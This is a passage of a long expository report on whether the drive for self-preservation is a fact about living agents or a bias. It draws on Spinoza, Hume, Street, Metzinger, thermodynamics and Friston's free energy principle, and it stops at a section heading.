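# Valuing one's own continued existence: thermodynamics, the free energy principle and the authority of survival

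## What it means to call the wish to go on existing a fact or a bias

Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps the behaving system in existence, and almost every living thing shows it. Most people also value their own survival, either for itself or for what it allows. There are two broad views of this wish to go on existing. On one view, it follows from what living or acting things are, so there is nothing in it to correct. On the other, it is a bias, a systematic departure from some standard of correct belief, consistent choice or proper response to reasons. The dispute draws on thermodynamics, theoretical biology, neuroscience and ethics.

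Two cases help keep its parts separate. A bacterium senses sugar in the water and swims towards it. The sugar feeds it, and without food it would die. A patient with advanced cancer hears from her doctors that a painful treatment will probably give her one more year. She asks about the side effects, thinks about what she would do with the year, and accepts.

It is natural to say of both that they are trying to stay alive. But that description runs together five claims:

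1. The system persists, that is, it continues to exist as the same system.
2. It behaves so as to persist: what it does helps to keep it in existence.
3. Persistence is its goal, and not just a by-product of some other goal.
4. It values persisting.
5. It has reason to value persisting.

### How the claims come apart

A system can persist without acting to keep itself in existence. Bacteria in a laboratory freezer can survive for years with their chemistry almost stopped, because the freezer preserves them and not because of anything they do. The same is partly true of a patient under general anaesthetic while a machine breathes for her.

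The swimming bacterium behaves so as to persist, but biologists and philosophers disagree about whether survival is its goal. Nahas and Sachs survey the options in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*. Some accounts define goals by how an organism is organised: if a highly organised system actively prevents its own dissolution, then survival is its goal. Others define goals only by behaviour. Dan McShea, for example, holds that an entity is goal-directed to the degree that it gets back on course after a disturbance more often than it would by chance, and reaches the same end by a longer path when it starts further away. He explains the behaviour by a "field" outside the entity, here the concentration of sugar in the water, without mentioning survival. If some other compound set off the same response but didn't feed the bacterium, McShea's account would give no reason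 to expect it to swim differently.

An agent is a system that directs its behaviour towards some outcomes rather than others, so the bacterium is an agent on either account. The patient is a reflective agent, because she can also ask whether to pursue the outcomes her behaviour is directed towards.

Even if survival is the bacterium's goal, the bacterium values it only if it treats survival as worth having, and accounts differ on what that takes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, distinguishes a basic evaluative tendency, an unreflective pull towards something experienced as called for, from a full evaluative judgement. She thinks chimpanzees have the basic tendency, and perhaps a bird that feeds its young has a more primitive version. A full judgement also requires language and the ability to step back from the judgement and question it, and the bacterium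 presumably has neither. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values more broadly as systematic preferences, which the bacterium would have. The broad definition is acceptable, but under it "the bacterium values sugar" means little more than that it reliably goes for sugar. We would then need another word for what the patient does when she decides that a year of life is worth the pain.

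Her own case shows the same gap. On accounts that look at organisation, her body has survival as its goal whatever she would say if asked. Even if she turned the treatment down because she no longer cared about the extra year, it would go on closing wounds and fighting infections.

The patient does care, but whether she has reason to is a separate question. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or valuing something, as opposed to a cause that merely moves someone to do it. Suppose she wants the year only to finish a book, but the treatment will leave her unable to write. She then values the year because of a false belief about what she could do with it.

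This last gap can also arise for people who don't believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Street gives the example of a constructivist view on which a person has a reason if and only if she would judge that she has it in reflective equilibrium, roughly the point at which her judgements, after full reflection, fit together. That view makes reasons depend on the person's own attitudes, but it still allows the patient to be wrong today about which reasons she has.

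The fifth claim also involves normative authority. A norm has authority over an agent if it gives the agent a reason to comply, which requires more than someone being able to apply the norm to it. Anyone can apply the norm "stay alive" to the bacterium and grade its movements as better or worse, but this does not show that the bacterium has a reason to make the better ones. A doctor can likewise grade the patient's choices by expected months of survival, and the patient can still ask why those months should determine what she chooses.

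### One causal story, two readings

People who call the wish to survive a fact about agents and people who call it a bias often agree about where it came from. Heylighen points out that a ball will not roll back after a push and a river does not refill itself in a drought, whereas a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Organisms have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and natural selection has removed the ones that were bad at it. This has left organisms with an internal drive, and with it a distinction between what helps them maintain themselves and what threatens them. Heylighen takes this distinction to be the origin of value.

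Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, starts from much the same biology but draws a very different conclusion. He says our deepest cognitive bias is "existence bias", the tendency to do almost anything to prolong our existence and to treat this as the default goal whenever we are uncertain, even where doing so breaks rules of rationality. He connects the bias with what the Buddha called the craving for existence, and with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that we predict our own future existence and then act to gather evidence for it.

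Metzinger judges this bias against our own best interest, and against our own values once someone has made them consistent. He cannot appeal to moral facts, since he thinks that normative sentences are neither true nor false. He imagines a superintelligence that respects human values, works out what they imply, and finds that conscious life on Earth contains more suffering than those who live it can recognise. It concludes that future self-conscious beings would be better off not coming into existence. Most people would reject the conclusion however good the arguments were, and Metzinger attributes this to the bias. He grants that the premise about suffering might be false.

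Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, finds the notion of existence bias useful but thinks the thought experiment leaves open the important choice of how to determine what people value. If the machine infers people's values from their choices, it will never find them biased, because whatever they choose counts as what they value. If it works from what better-informed and more consistent versions of them would want, there are many ways to remove the inconsistencies, and somebody has to pick one. People could also decide in advance that their preference for continued existence is an axiom and not open to correction. I take Gloor's general point to be that a charge of bias is incomplete until someone names the standard and says why it should govern the person in question.

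### What an explanation can do to a value

Knowing why someone holds a value can support the value, undermine it or leave it as it was. The patient may want the year because her daughter is expecting a child and she hopes to meet it. This explanation supports her valuing the year, since it names something that makes the year worth having. Or a drug may have made her frightened of everything, so that she would cling to the year whatever it held. That explanation undermines the value, because her wanting the year is no longer evidence of whether it is worth wanting. Or she may come from a stubborn family and have learned early never to give up. That explanation leaves the value about as well supported as it was, since everyone gets their values from somewhere.

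The effect of an evolutionary explanation is less obvious. Street lists six judgements about reasons that people hold across times and cultures. The first is that if something promotes one's survival, that counts in its favour. The rough explanation is that a creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to do something would do things like run off cliffs, and so would leave few descendants with the same tendency.

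Suppose some truths about value hold independently of everyone's attitudes. If selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, the history would support the judgement. Street thinks this is bad science, because the judgement spread through its effects on reproduction and its truth adds nothing to the explanation. But if selection had no connection with the truths, the history undermines the judgement and most of our other values. She finds that result implausible and concludes that we should stop supposing that there are such independent truths. If truths about reasons depend instead on what agents value on reflection, the history explains how agents came by their starting values, and the fact that the causes were not rational is no objection to those values.

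So the same facts about selection can play any of the three roles, depending on what one thinks reasons are. Street makes her argument conditional on an evolutionary picture whose details she doubts. She thinks it plausible that basic tendencies were heritable, but implausible that full judgements are. Selection may therefore explain the pull the patient feels towards staying alive, but more is needed to explain why she endorses that pull after thinking about it for a week.

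### Hume's demand

An explanation tells us what is the case, but the fifth claim is about what someone ought to value. The is–ought gap is the claim that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone. It goes back to Hume, in *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, the paragraph that closes the first section on morals in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume complains that in every system of morality he has met, the author reasons for a while about God or human affairs in sentences that use "is", then suddenly uses "ought" in every sentence. Because "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", Hume says the author must explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it. He says that such a deduction seems inconceivable, which is slightly weaker than the modern claim that it is impossible.

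An example of the kind of inference he had in mind is that the patient's body works to keep itself alive, so she ought to accept the treatment. This does not follow without a further premise, such as that people ought to do whatever their bodies work towards. The dispute is then about that premise, which few people would accept in general.

The first four claims look like claims of fact. A psychologist could establish even "she values the year" without taking a view on whether she should. That would put the "ought" in the fifth claim alone. However, Hume remarks that the change from "is" to "ought" is imperceptible, and it may happen earlier than it seems to. Nahas and Sachs report that Denis Walsh defines agency through a cluster of concepts, including "normative requirement". Either an account like this has assumed an "ought" at the stage of goals, or it has the explanation Hume asked for.

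In *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, the section that leads up to his paragraph, Hume gives the example of an oak that drops an acorn. The sapling grows until it outgrows and kills the parent tree. It then stands in the same relation to that tree as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody finds the sapling guilty, so guilt cannot consist in that relation. A parallel argument applies to survival. The bacterium and the patient both act in ways that keep them alive. If that relation by itself gave an agent a reason, the bacterium would have a reason too. Some people will accept this, but anyone who does not will have to find the source of the patient's reason in something that she has and the bacterium lacks.

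In the same section, Hume also requires anyone who claims that a standard binds every rational mind to show that the standard has a necessary connection with the will. The drive to survive moves nearly everyone, but some patients decline the treatment, so its connection with the will is not necessary as it stands. The fact that the drive moves people also doesn't, by itself, give them a reason to follow it.

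### Spinoza's striving

In the seventeenth century, Spinoza gave an early form of the view that the wish to persist is a fact about what things are. In *Ethics*, part 3, proposition 6, he states that each thing, so far as it depends on itself, "endeavours to persist in its own being". In proposition 7 he adds that this endeavour (*conatus* in Latin, often translated as "striving") is "nothing else but the actual essence of the thing in question". The claim covers stones as well as people, and Spinoza treats human desire, which he defines as appetite together with consciousness of it, as a special case.

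Spinoza's proof starts from proposition 4, that only an external cause can destroy a thing. He thinks this is self-evident, because a thing's definition affirms its essence and so contains nothing that could take the essence away. In proposition 5 he infers that two things cannot belong to the same subject if one can destroy the other. In proposition 6 he adds, from part 1, that particular things express God's power in a determinate way. He concludes that each thing must strive to persist, because it expresses power, contains nothing that could destroy it and is opposed to whatever could.

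Readers have objected to nearly every step of Spinoza's argument. A lit candle and a time bomb seem to destroy themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) observes. Spinoza would have to reply that they are not genuine single things, or that the cause of their destruction is external to their essence. The same entry raises a more serious objection. Even if nothing strives to destroy itself, it does not follow that everything strives to persist, since a thing might strive for something else. In Jonathan Bennett's version, proposition 5 shows at most that a thing is unlike whatever would destroy it, but proposition 6 requires it to exert itself against its destroyers.

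Viljanen, in *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine*, defends the proof as basically valid. On his reading, "the thing itself" means the thing as determined by its definable essence alone, which secures proposition 4. A thing's resistance to destruction then follows from the premise about God's power, which Bennett leaves out of the proof. This seems a fair answer to Bennett, but it gives readers who do not share Spinoza's views about God and essences much less reason to accept the conclusion.

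The Stanford entry notes that proposition 6 is most plausible for ordinary objects as a principle of inertia, on which a thing stays in its present state until something outside changes it. But Spinoza's psychology needs people who actively preserve themselves and seek to increase their power. A system can persist through inertia without having persistence as its goal, let alone valuing it.

In the note to proposition 9, Spinoza writes that "we deem a thing to be good, because we strive for it", and not the other way round. If he is right, this explains why people who strive to survive call survival good, but it leaves open whether they have reason to. In part 4 he identifies virtue with the power to preserve one's being, and on the Stanford entry's reading he regards the pursuit of other ends, such as the greedy man's fixation on money, as a product of confused ideas. Spinoza therefore thinks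 people are mistaken when they neglect to preserve themselves, which is almost exactly the reverse of Metzinger's diagnosis.

The rest of this report covers the physics of living systems first, because the later explanations depend on it, and then Friston's free energy principle, self-maintenance, natural selection and the usefulness of staying alive. We need to know how many of the five claims each of these supports before we can say whether any of them gives an agent a reason to value survival, and in which cases valuing it is a mistake.

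## How living things stay away from thermodynamic equilibrium

Most ordered things decay if nobody maintains them. Soup cools, ink spreads through water and iron rusts. But a human body keeps its temperature, shape and chemical balance for decades. Physics explains how this is possible, and its explanation is the first candidate basis for the wish to survive, because it seems to show that living things have to work against their own decay.

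### Entropy, equilibrium and free energy

A box of gas has measurable properties, such as pressure and temperature, and an exact microscopic arrangement, which is the position and velocity of every molecule. Many arrangements give the same pressure and temperature, and entropy measures how many. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the arrangements have unequal probabilities pᵢ, the formula becomes S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Gas squeezed into one corner of the box has low entropy because few arrangements put every molecule there.

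The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system (one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings) practically never falls. Gases spread out, temperatures even out, and chemical reactions run until they balance. This process ends in thermodynamic equilibrium, a state with no net changes or flows.

Thermodynamic free energy is the energy in a system that is available to do work. For a system of fixed volume in surroundings at temperature T, physicists define it as F = E − TS, where E is the system's average energy. F is lowest at equilibrium, and the amount by which it exceeds that minimum is the most work the system can do on its way there. The air in a room holds a lot of energy, but if it is all at one temperature no engine can run on it. Sugar and oxygen at the same temperature can power a muscle. (Friston's variational free energy, which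 the next section covers, is a statistical quantity and not an amount of energy.)

### Why a living body does not break the second law

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger gave the best-known account of how organisms avoid equilibrium in *What Is Life?* (1944). An organism is a very improbable arrangement of matter, and the second law seems to require it to run down quickly to equilibrium, which would mean death. Schrödinger answered that it feeds on "negative entropy", meaning that it takes in highly ordered matter as food and gives out less ordered matter and heat. In a note to a later edition, he added that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing for physicists.

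The second law applies to isolated systems, but an organism is an open system. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes the traditional way to calculate an open system's entropy change, which is to add up the entropy that irreversible processes produce inside it and the entropy that flows in or out. The internal production is never negative. But if the net outflow of entropy at least matches this production, the system's entropy can stay constant or fall while the total entropy of the system and its surroundings increases.

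A resting adult gives off heat at about 100 watts, or 100 joules per second. If the room is at 293 K (20 °C), this adds 100 / 293 ≈ 0.34 joules per kelvin to the entropy of the room every second. The skin is a little warmer than the room, at perhaps 306 K, so about 0.33 of this leaves the body with the heat, and the rest arises as the heat spreads into cooler air. (The sum leaves out the smaller flows of entropy in food, breath and sweat.)

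Over a day the heat comes to 8.6 million joules, or about 2,060 kilocalories, roughly what such a person eats. So nearly as much energy leaves the body as enters it. The person has used up free energy, because the energy came in as food and oxygen, which could do work, and left as lukewarm heat, which can do almost none.

Some nonliving systems also keep their order in this way. The chemist Ilya Prigogine introduced the term "dissipative structure" for an organised pattern that exists only while energy or matter flows through it. His standard example was the convection cell, or Bénard cell. When a thin layer of liquid is heated from below and the temperature difference between its bottom and top becomes large enough, the liquid forms a regular pattern of cells in which warm liquid rises and cool liquid sinks. The pattern disappears when the heating stops. A hurricane similarly depends on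 a flow of energy from the warm ocean to the cold upper air. A salt crystal, by contrast, is ordered at equilibrium and needs no such flow.

Heylighen classes organisms as dissipative structures too, since they take in food, oxygen or sunlight and expel waste. If that is right, the need for a constant supply of free energy can't be what makes survival matter to an organism, unless survival also matters to a convection cell, which has the same need. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, accordingly requires a living system to regulate itself and adapt to changes outside it, as well as being open.

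### How far from equilibrium?

We can put a number on how far a system is from equilibrium. Let p be the probability distribution over the system's microscopic states as it actually is, and let π be the distribution it would have at equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T. Then

F(p) − F(π) = kT × D(p‖π), where D(p‖π) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / πᵢ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. The formula follows from the definition of free energy. At equilibrium, a state with energy Eᵢ has probability πᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/kT) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into D and multiplying by kT gives F(p), which is the average energy minus T times the entropy, plus kT ln Z, which is −F(π).

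For example, suppose a box contains one molecule, which at equilibrium is equally likely to be in either half. If it is certainly in the left half, D = ln 2, and the free energy above equilibrium is kT ln 2, or about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. In principle, someone could extract that much work by letting the molecule push a piston into the empty half.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, point out that the formula gives the extractable work only if the system is cut off from its environment and connected to a single heat bath. A convection cell between a hot plate and a cold one settles into a steady state with heat still flowing through it. It has no equilibrium distribution to compare with, so D may be undefined. The same problem can arise for open systems in general.

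Even where the formula applies, a large value doesn't mean that the system is alive. A charged battery and a loaf of bread are both far from equilibrium. An animal that died an hour ago is nearly as far from equilibrium as it was when alive, which is why scavengers can live on it. But the dead animal no longer replaces the free energy it loses.

### What it costs to make a copy

Organisms also grow and reproduce, and the physicist Jeremy England asked whether thermodynamics sets a minimum price for that. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, starts from a general relation between entropy and irreversibility. If a process is much more likely to run forwards than backwards, it must on average produce entropy:

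total entropy produced ≥ k ln (probability of the forward process / probability of the reverse).

A process a thousand times more likely than its reverse must therefore produce at least 6.9k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Bacteria often divide, but nobody has ever seen two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and the food that went into making the other, so cell division must produce a lot of entropy. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives the same relation from deterministic rather than random microscopic motion, and describes the physics behind it as serious.

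England then applies this to a population in which each individual makes copies at rate g and decays at rate δ. The entropy produced per copy, in units of k, must be at least ln(g/δ). For a given rate of decay, a replicator that gives off more heat can therefore grow faster, though it won't necessarily do so. A replicator that lasts longer must also give off more heat to be able to grow at the same rate. England estimates that a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour and whose bonds last about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The actual reaction releases about 10. The same reaction with DNA, which lasts far longer, would have to release 16, so the same energy source could not drive it at that speed.

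For the bacterium *E. coli*, England needed the probability that a cell turns back into its ingredients. He assumed this is less likely than all of the cell's roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds (the links in its proteins) breaking by themselves. With a division time of 20 minutes and a lifetime of 600 years per bond, the cell gives off less than six times the minimum heat, which England finds remarkably efficient. He adds that the second law might allow the bacterium to grow dramatically faster for the same heat, and that the speed of its chemistry probably limits it more.

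Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general relation but argues that the formula with g and δ is usually misread, because "decay" in England's derivation means a copy's return to the exact ingredients that went into it. Thermodynamics ties the rate of every reaction to the rate of its reverse, so copying must be favoured over un-copying by the same factor as spontaneous formation is over spontaneous decay. If copies mostly disappear by falling apart into their ingredients unaided, they must also mostly appear unaided, and then they are not replicating. No replicator can therefore have both of the fixed rates that the formula assumes.

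Real bacteria die in other ways and leave other remains. About 5 in 10,000 die per generation, and if we use that figure for δ, a bacterium must dissipate at least 7.6 kT to produce another. This is less than a cell releases by splitting one molecule of ATP, its common fuel, whereas England's own estimate for a division is about 330 billion kT. The bound still holds but is too low to be useful in practice. The "six times" estimate also depends on whether a cell is more likely to turn back into food or to have all its bonds break, and Kolchinsky doubts that anyone can rank such improbable events. His objections seem to refute a universal law connecting growth, death and heat. The weaker conclusion that irreversible processes such as growth must produce entropy still holds.

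England's later proposal of "dissipative adaptation", from 2015, concerns matter that an outside source repeatedly drives, for instance by shaking it or shining light on it. If a clump of particles absorbs a burst of energy, changes shape, and loses the energy as heat, the change is hard to undo because the heat would have to come back. Over time the clump can accumulate such changes and end up in a shape that looks fitted to the source.

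In this way, matter could come to look adapted without natural selection. The claim is about which histories are likely under certain conditions. It does not imply that matter always moves towards the arrangement that dissipates the most energy, since some arrangements are too hard to reach. It also does not imply that the clump will copy itself or come alive. The clump's shape reflects how it absorbed energy in the past, and that shape need not help it last.

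### Metal beads that seem to forage

De Bari and colleagues (2024) studied a non-living system whose behaviour looks much more like that of an organism. It consists of metal beads in a thin layer of oil in a dish. A high voltage between a source electrode and a grounded ring drives a current, and as the current flows, the beads join up into a branching tree that attaches to the wall of the dish. Dixon and colleagues (2015) reported a run with 60 millilitres of oil and 26,000 volts in which the tree formed 40 to 45 seconds after the start, and the rate of entropy production rose sharply at the same time.

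Once formed, a tree grows and repairs itself after damage. It moves towards sources of energy and changes its shape to get round obstacles. It also sweeps back and forth across the oil, collecting the charge built up on the surface. De Bari and colleagues suggest that it follows a simple norm, "behave so as to persist".

However, the trees' measured behaviour can also be described as a tendency towards states in which more current flows and entropy production is higher. Some physicists hold that systems kept away from equilibrium tend to do this in general, but this "principle of maximum entropy production" is disputed. If the principle explains the trees' behaviour, they keep their structure because it carries current well, and their persistence is a by-product.

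On McShea's account of goals, the tree is goal-directed because it gets back on course after a disturbance. But this doesn't settle whether its goal is to persist or to carry more current, because the two go together in these experiments. A better test would use a dish in which the current would be higher if the tree broke up. If the tree did break up, it would be hard to maintain that persistence had been its goal. If it held together, the case for a norm of persistence would be stronger, although the tree might just be stuck in a stable arrangement.

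### When information helps a system to persist

A convection cell doesn't have to find the hot plate it needs, whereas a bacterium often has to find its sugar, which requires its internal state to depend on where the sugar is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's main proposal makes this difference measurable. They begin with "syntactic" information, which is any statistical correlation between a system and its environment. The part of this information that makes a causal difference to whether the system stays in existence is "semantic", or meaningful to the system. One tests for it by scrambling the correlation and comparing how well the system persists with and without it.

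They illustrate the test with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster over the next year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air is much the same an hour later. But a bird that has hidden its food for the winter and is then moved to a random forest can't find the food and is more likely to die. The bird's memory of its hiding places is meaningful in this sense, and the hurricane has nothing comparable.

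The test requires a measure of how well the system persists, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call its viability. They measure it by the negative of the entropy of the system's states. One reason is that an organism is alive in only a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in. For *E. coli* they cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of its atoms outnumber the living ones by about 2 to the power of 46 million. If a system's probability is spread over a large part of its possible states, very little of that probability can fall on the living ones.

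Their worked model has five locations in a row. An agent starts at location 3, and food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent has an internal target, which in the normal case is where the food is. At each step it moves towards the target, and it eats if it comes within one location of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a "death" condition with very high entropy, from which the chance of return is about 1 in 10³⁴.

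The agent begins with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food's location, but not all of this affects whether it survives. The agent can eat at once if the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, so it only needs to distinguish "location 1", "location 5" and "somewhere in the middle". These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so distinguishing them takes 1.37 bits, which means about 60 per cent of the information is meaningful.

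When Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble all of the agent's information about the food, its target no longer depends on where the food is. The agent sometimes walks the wrong way and starves, and after five steps its entropy is 22.1 bits higher than without scrambling. It loses about 9.5 bits of viability for each bit of information scrambled. The minimum work needed to acquire one bit could instead have lowered the agent's entropy by one bit.

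The gain can be far larger with real food. They imagine a hamburger with a million joules of free energy in one of two places, and an agent with time to visit only one. Knowing which place holds the hamburger requires at least kT ln 2 of work, the same 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules as in the one-molecule box. Without that knowledge, the agent gets half a million joules less on average.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge two weaknesses in the model as an account of persistence. The first is that low entropy doesn't guarantee that the same system is still there. A human who somehow turned into a rhinoceros might score just as well, since both have low entropy. The second is that the scientist chooses the measure of viability. They reply that, unlike an arbitrary goal, continued existence can be defined for any physical system and is needed for almost any other goal an agent might have. This may justify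 using the measure, but it shows only that survival is useful to the agent, not that survival is its goal.

They also built a version of the agent that moves away from food. This agent's information has negative value, since the agent would do better without it. Both agents obey the same physics, and they behave differently because the programmers gave them different rules. So the framework can measure how much a system's information contributes to its survival, but it does not explain why the system uses the information one way rather than another.

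### A condition, but not yet a drive

Physics therefore supports the conditional claim that if an active organism is to stay alive, it must replace the free energy it uses and get rid of the entropy it produces. (The bacteria in the freezer barely need to, because their chemistry has almost stopped.) But the second law does not favour organisms that meet this condition over those that don't. Total entropy rises whether a patient eats or starves, and both outcomes are consistent with the law. Needing free energy does not by itself give an organism a tendency to seek it, just as needing petrol does not give a car a tendency to look for a petrol station.

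Something can last a long time without having a drive to last. A hurricane, for example, lasts as long as the ocean under it stays warm. A bacterium's survival is better evidence of such a drive, because its food moves around and a bacterium that swam at random would probably starve sooner. But natural selection explains why it swims towards sugar, as it does in Heylighen's account of the internal drive.

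Physics also does not determine what counts as the thing that persists. England remarks that the "self" in self-replication appears only once an observer has decided which arrangements of atoms count as a bacterium. The atoms of the bacterium and the sugar follow the same laws, and nothing in those laws identifies the bacterium as the thing to be kept going.

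## How the free energy principle gets from persisting to avoiding surprise

Physics leaves open which atoms count as the thing that persists, so a theory of persistence has to begin with a definition, as Karl Friston's free energy principle does. The principle is that we can describe any system that remains distinct from its surroundings as minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts by asking what other properties something must have if it exists, in the sense that it has characteristic states or behaviour.

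Their answer seems to derive something like self-preservation from mere existence. If every persisting thing avoids the states that are improbable for it, and starving or freezing is improbable for a living thing, then avoiding death would follow from what it means to persist. Some steps in this derivation are much more secure than others.

### Returning to the same states

A thing that persists keeps returning to a limited set of states. A healthy person's core temperature, for example, varies but stays near 37 °C. Surprisal measures how improbable a state is for a given system. It is the negative natural logarithm of the state's probability, −ln p, measured in nats. A state that is certain has a surprisal of 0, a state with probability 1/2 has 0.69, and a one-in-a-million state has 13.8. Surprisal does not measure how bad a state is or how startled anyone feels.

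The entropy formula for unequal probabilities, without Boltzmann's constant, is −Σ p ln p, which is average surprisal. A system that divides its time evenly between four states has an average surprisal of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and one that divides it evenly between a million states has 13.8 nats. So a system that keeps to few states has low average surprisal by definition. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, makes this step by assuming that the system is ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in a state over a long period equals the probability of finding it there at a random moment.

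Friston's later papers assume a non-equilibrium steady state, in which the probabilities of the system's states no longer change although energy still flows through it. Random disturbances tend to spread any system over more and more states. If the spread stays the same, some other part of the motion must be bringing the system back. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, write the average motion as

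f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x).

Here ℑ(x) is the surprisal of state x, ∇ℑ(x) is its slope, and Γ is the strength of the random disturbances. Q describes "solenoidal" flow, which circulates among equally probable states, as a walker might circle a hill without climbing it. The Γ term always points towards states with lower surprisal.

Body temperature is a simple example. Suppose the body corrects any deviation from 37 °C at a speed proportional to the deviation, while random disturbances move the temperature up and down. In the long run, the temperature follows a bell curve around 37 °C. If the standard deviation is 0.3 °C, the surprisal of 37.3 °C is 0.5 nats higher than that of 37 °C, and the surprisal of 38.5 °C is 12.5 nats higher. Multiplying the slope of surprisal by the strength of the disturbances gives the speed of correction, so "the body corrects deviations from 37 °C" and "the body descends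 its surprisal" describe the same equation.

### Inside and outside

We also need to know where the system stops. Friston draws the line with a Markov blanket, a term from the statistics of networks. It is the set of states that separates a system's inside from its outside, so that each influences the other only through the set. In statistical terms, once we know the state of the blanket, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

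p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside acts on the inside, and active states, through which the inside acts on the outside. In Friston's example of a cell, the membrane supplies the sensory states, and the protein filaments underneath it, which can change the cell's shape, supply the active ones. He thinks a candle flame has no blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. But he expects blankets almost everywhere else, because if forces act only over short distances, whatever lies between two distant systems will separate them.

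Friston and colleagues point out that a mercury thermometer also has a blanket. The external state is the air temperature, the sensory state is the temperature of the mercury, the active state is the mercury's volume, and the internal state is the height of the column. If we know the volume, we learn nothing more about the height from the air temperature. Each height corresponds to a range of likely air temperatures. We can therefore describe the thermometer either as mercury that expands in the heat or as a system that infers the air temperature.

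### A quantity that is never smaller than surprisal

The system cannot directly observe what lies outside its blanket, but the probability of an observation depends on everything outside that might have caused it. To compute the observation's surprisal, the system would have to add up all those possibilities, which is infeasible in any realistic environment. Statisticians face the same problem and get round it by minimising a quantity that is easier to calculate.

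Let o be the observation, meaning the state of the sensory part of the blanket, and let h be the hidden state outside. The internal states encode a probability distribution over the hidden states, q(h). Friston calls this a "belief", in a sense so thin that a column of mercury can have one. Variational free energy is

F = D(q ‖ p(h|o)) − ln p(o).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and p(h|o) is the correct distribution for the hidden state given the observation. Since D is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprisal, −ln p(o). F also equals Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / p(o, h)], which contains only q and the joint probabilities of observations and hidden states, so the system can lower F without computing p(o).

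Suppose, with invented figures, that the water around a bacterium is rich in sugar with probability 0.9 and poor with probability 0.1. One of its receptors is empty with probability 0.2 in rich water and 0.7 in poor water. The probability of observing an empty receptor is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25, so the surprisal of that observation is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats. Given an empty receptor, the correct distribution for the hidden state, the sugar level of the water, is 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72 for rich and 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28 for poor.

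If the bacterium's internal state encodes even odds, q differs from the correct distribution by 0.108 nats, and F is 1.494. The internal state can then change until q is correct, which lowers F to 1.386. Changing q can't lower F any further, because it doesn't change the receptor's state. But if the bacterium swims until the receptor fills, it gets the other observation, which has a probability of 0.75 and a surprisal of 0.288.

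| Stage | Receptor | q (rich, poor) | Surprisal | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | empty | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.386 | 0.108 | 1.494 |
| Belief corrected | empty | 0.72, 0.28 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| After swimming | full | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.625 |
| Belief corrected again | full | 0.96, 0.04 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.288 |

So a system can lower F in two ways. Its internal states can improve q, which corresponds to perception, or it can act to change the observation. In the account of action that Friston calls active inference, an agent acts to make its observations match those it expects. Bayesian statisticians treat the probability of an observation under a model as evidence for the model. Friston and colleagues call lowering surprisal "self-evidencing", a term from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, because it gathers evidence for the model that describes the system's own existence.

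The result depends on the figure of 0.9, which under the free energy principle comes from the steady state, meaning where bacteria of this kind usually are. If they were usually in poor water, the two probabilities would be swapped. An empty receptor would then have a surprisal of 0.431 and a full one 1.050, so the same calculation would favour keeping the receptor empty. Whether such an expectation amounts to a preference is discussed in the next section.

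### Free energy in name only

Variational free energy is a pure number, whereas thermodynamic free energy is measured in joules. In the example, F fell from 1.494 to 0.288 while the bacterium's stock of fuel, if anything, shrank, because swimming uses fuel. The bacterium could also double its ATP without changing F. Living things have to maintain their supply of thermodynamic free energy, but according to Friston's principle they keep variational free energy low.

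Thermodynamic and variational free energy share a name because their formulas have the same form. Thermodynamic free energy is E − TS. Variational free energy is the average of −ln p(o, h), which corresponds to energy, minus the entropy of q. On some accounts, the physicist Richard Feynman introduced variational free energy to avoid difficult integrals in quantum theory. According to *Improving the Minimum Free Energy Principle to the Maximum Information Efficiency Principle*, Geoffrey Hinton and a colleague used it to train neural networks in 1993, and Friston then applied it to neuroscience.

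### From the brain to everything

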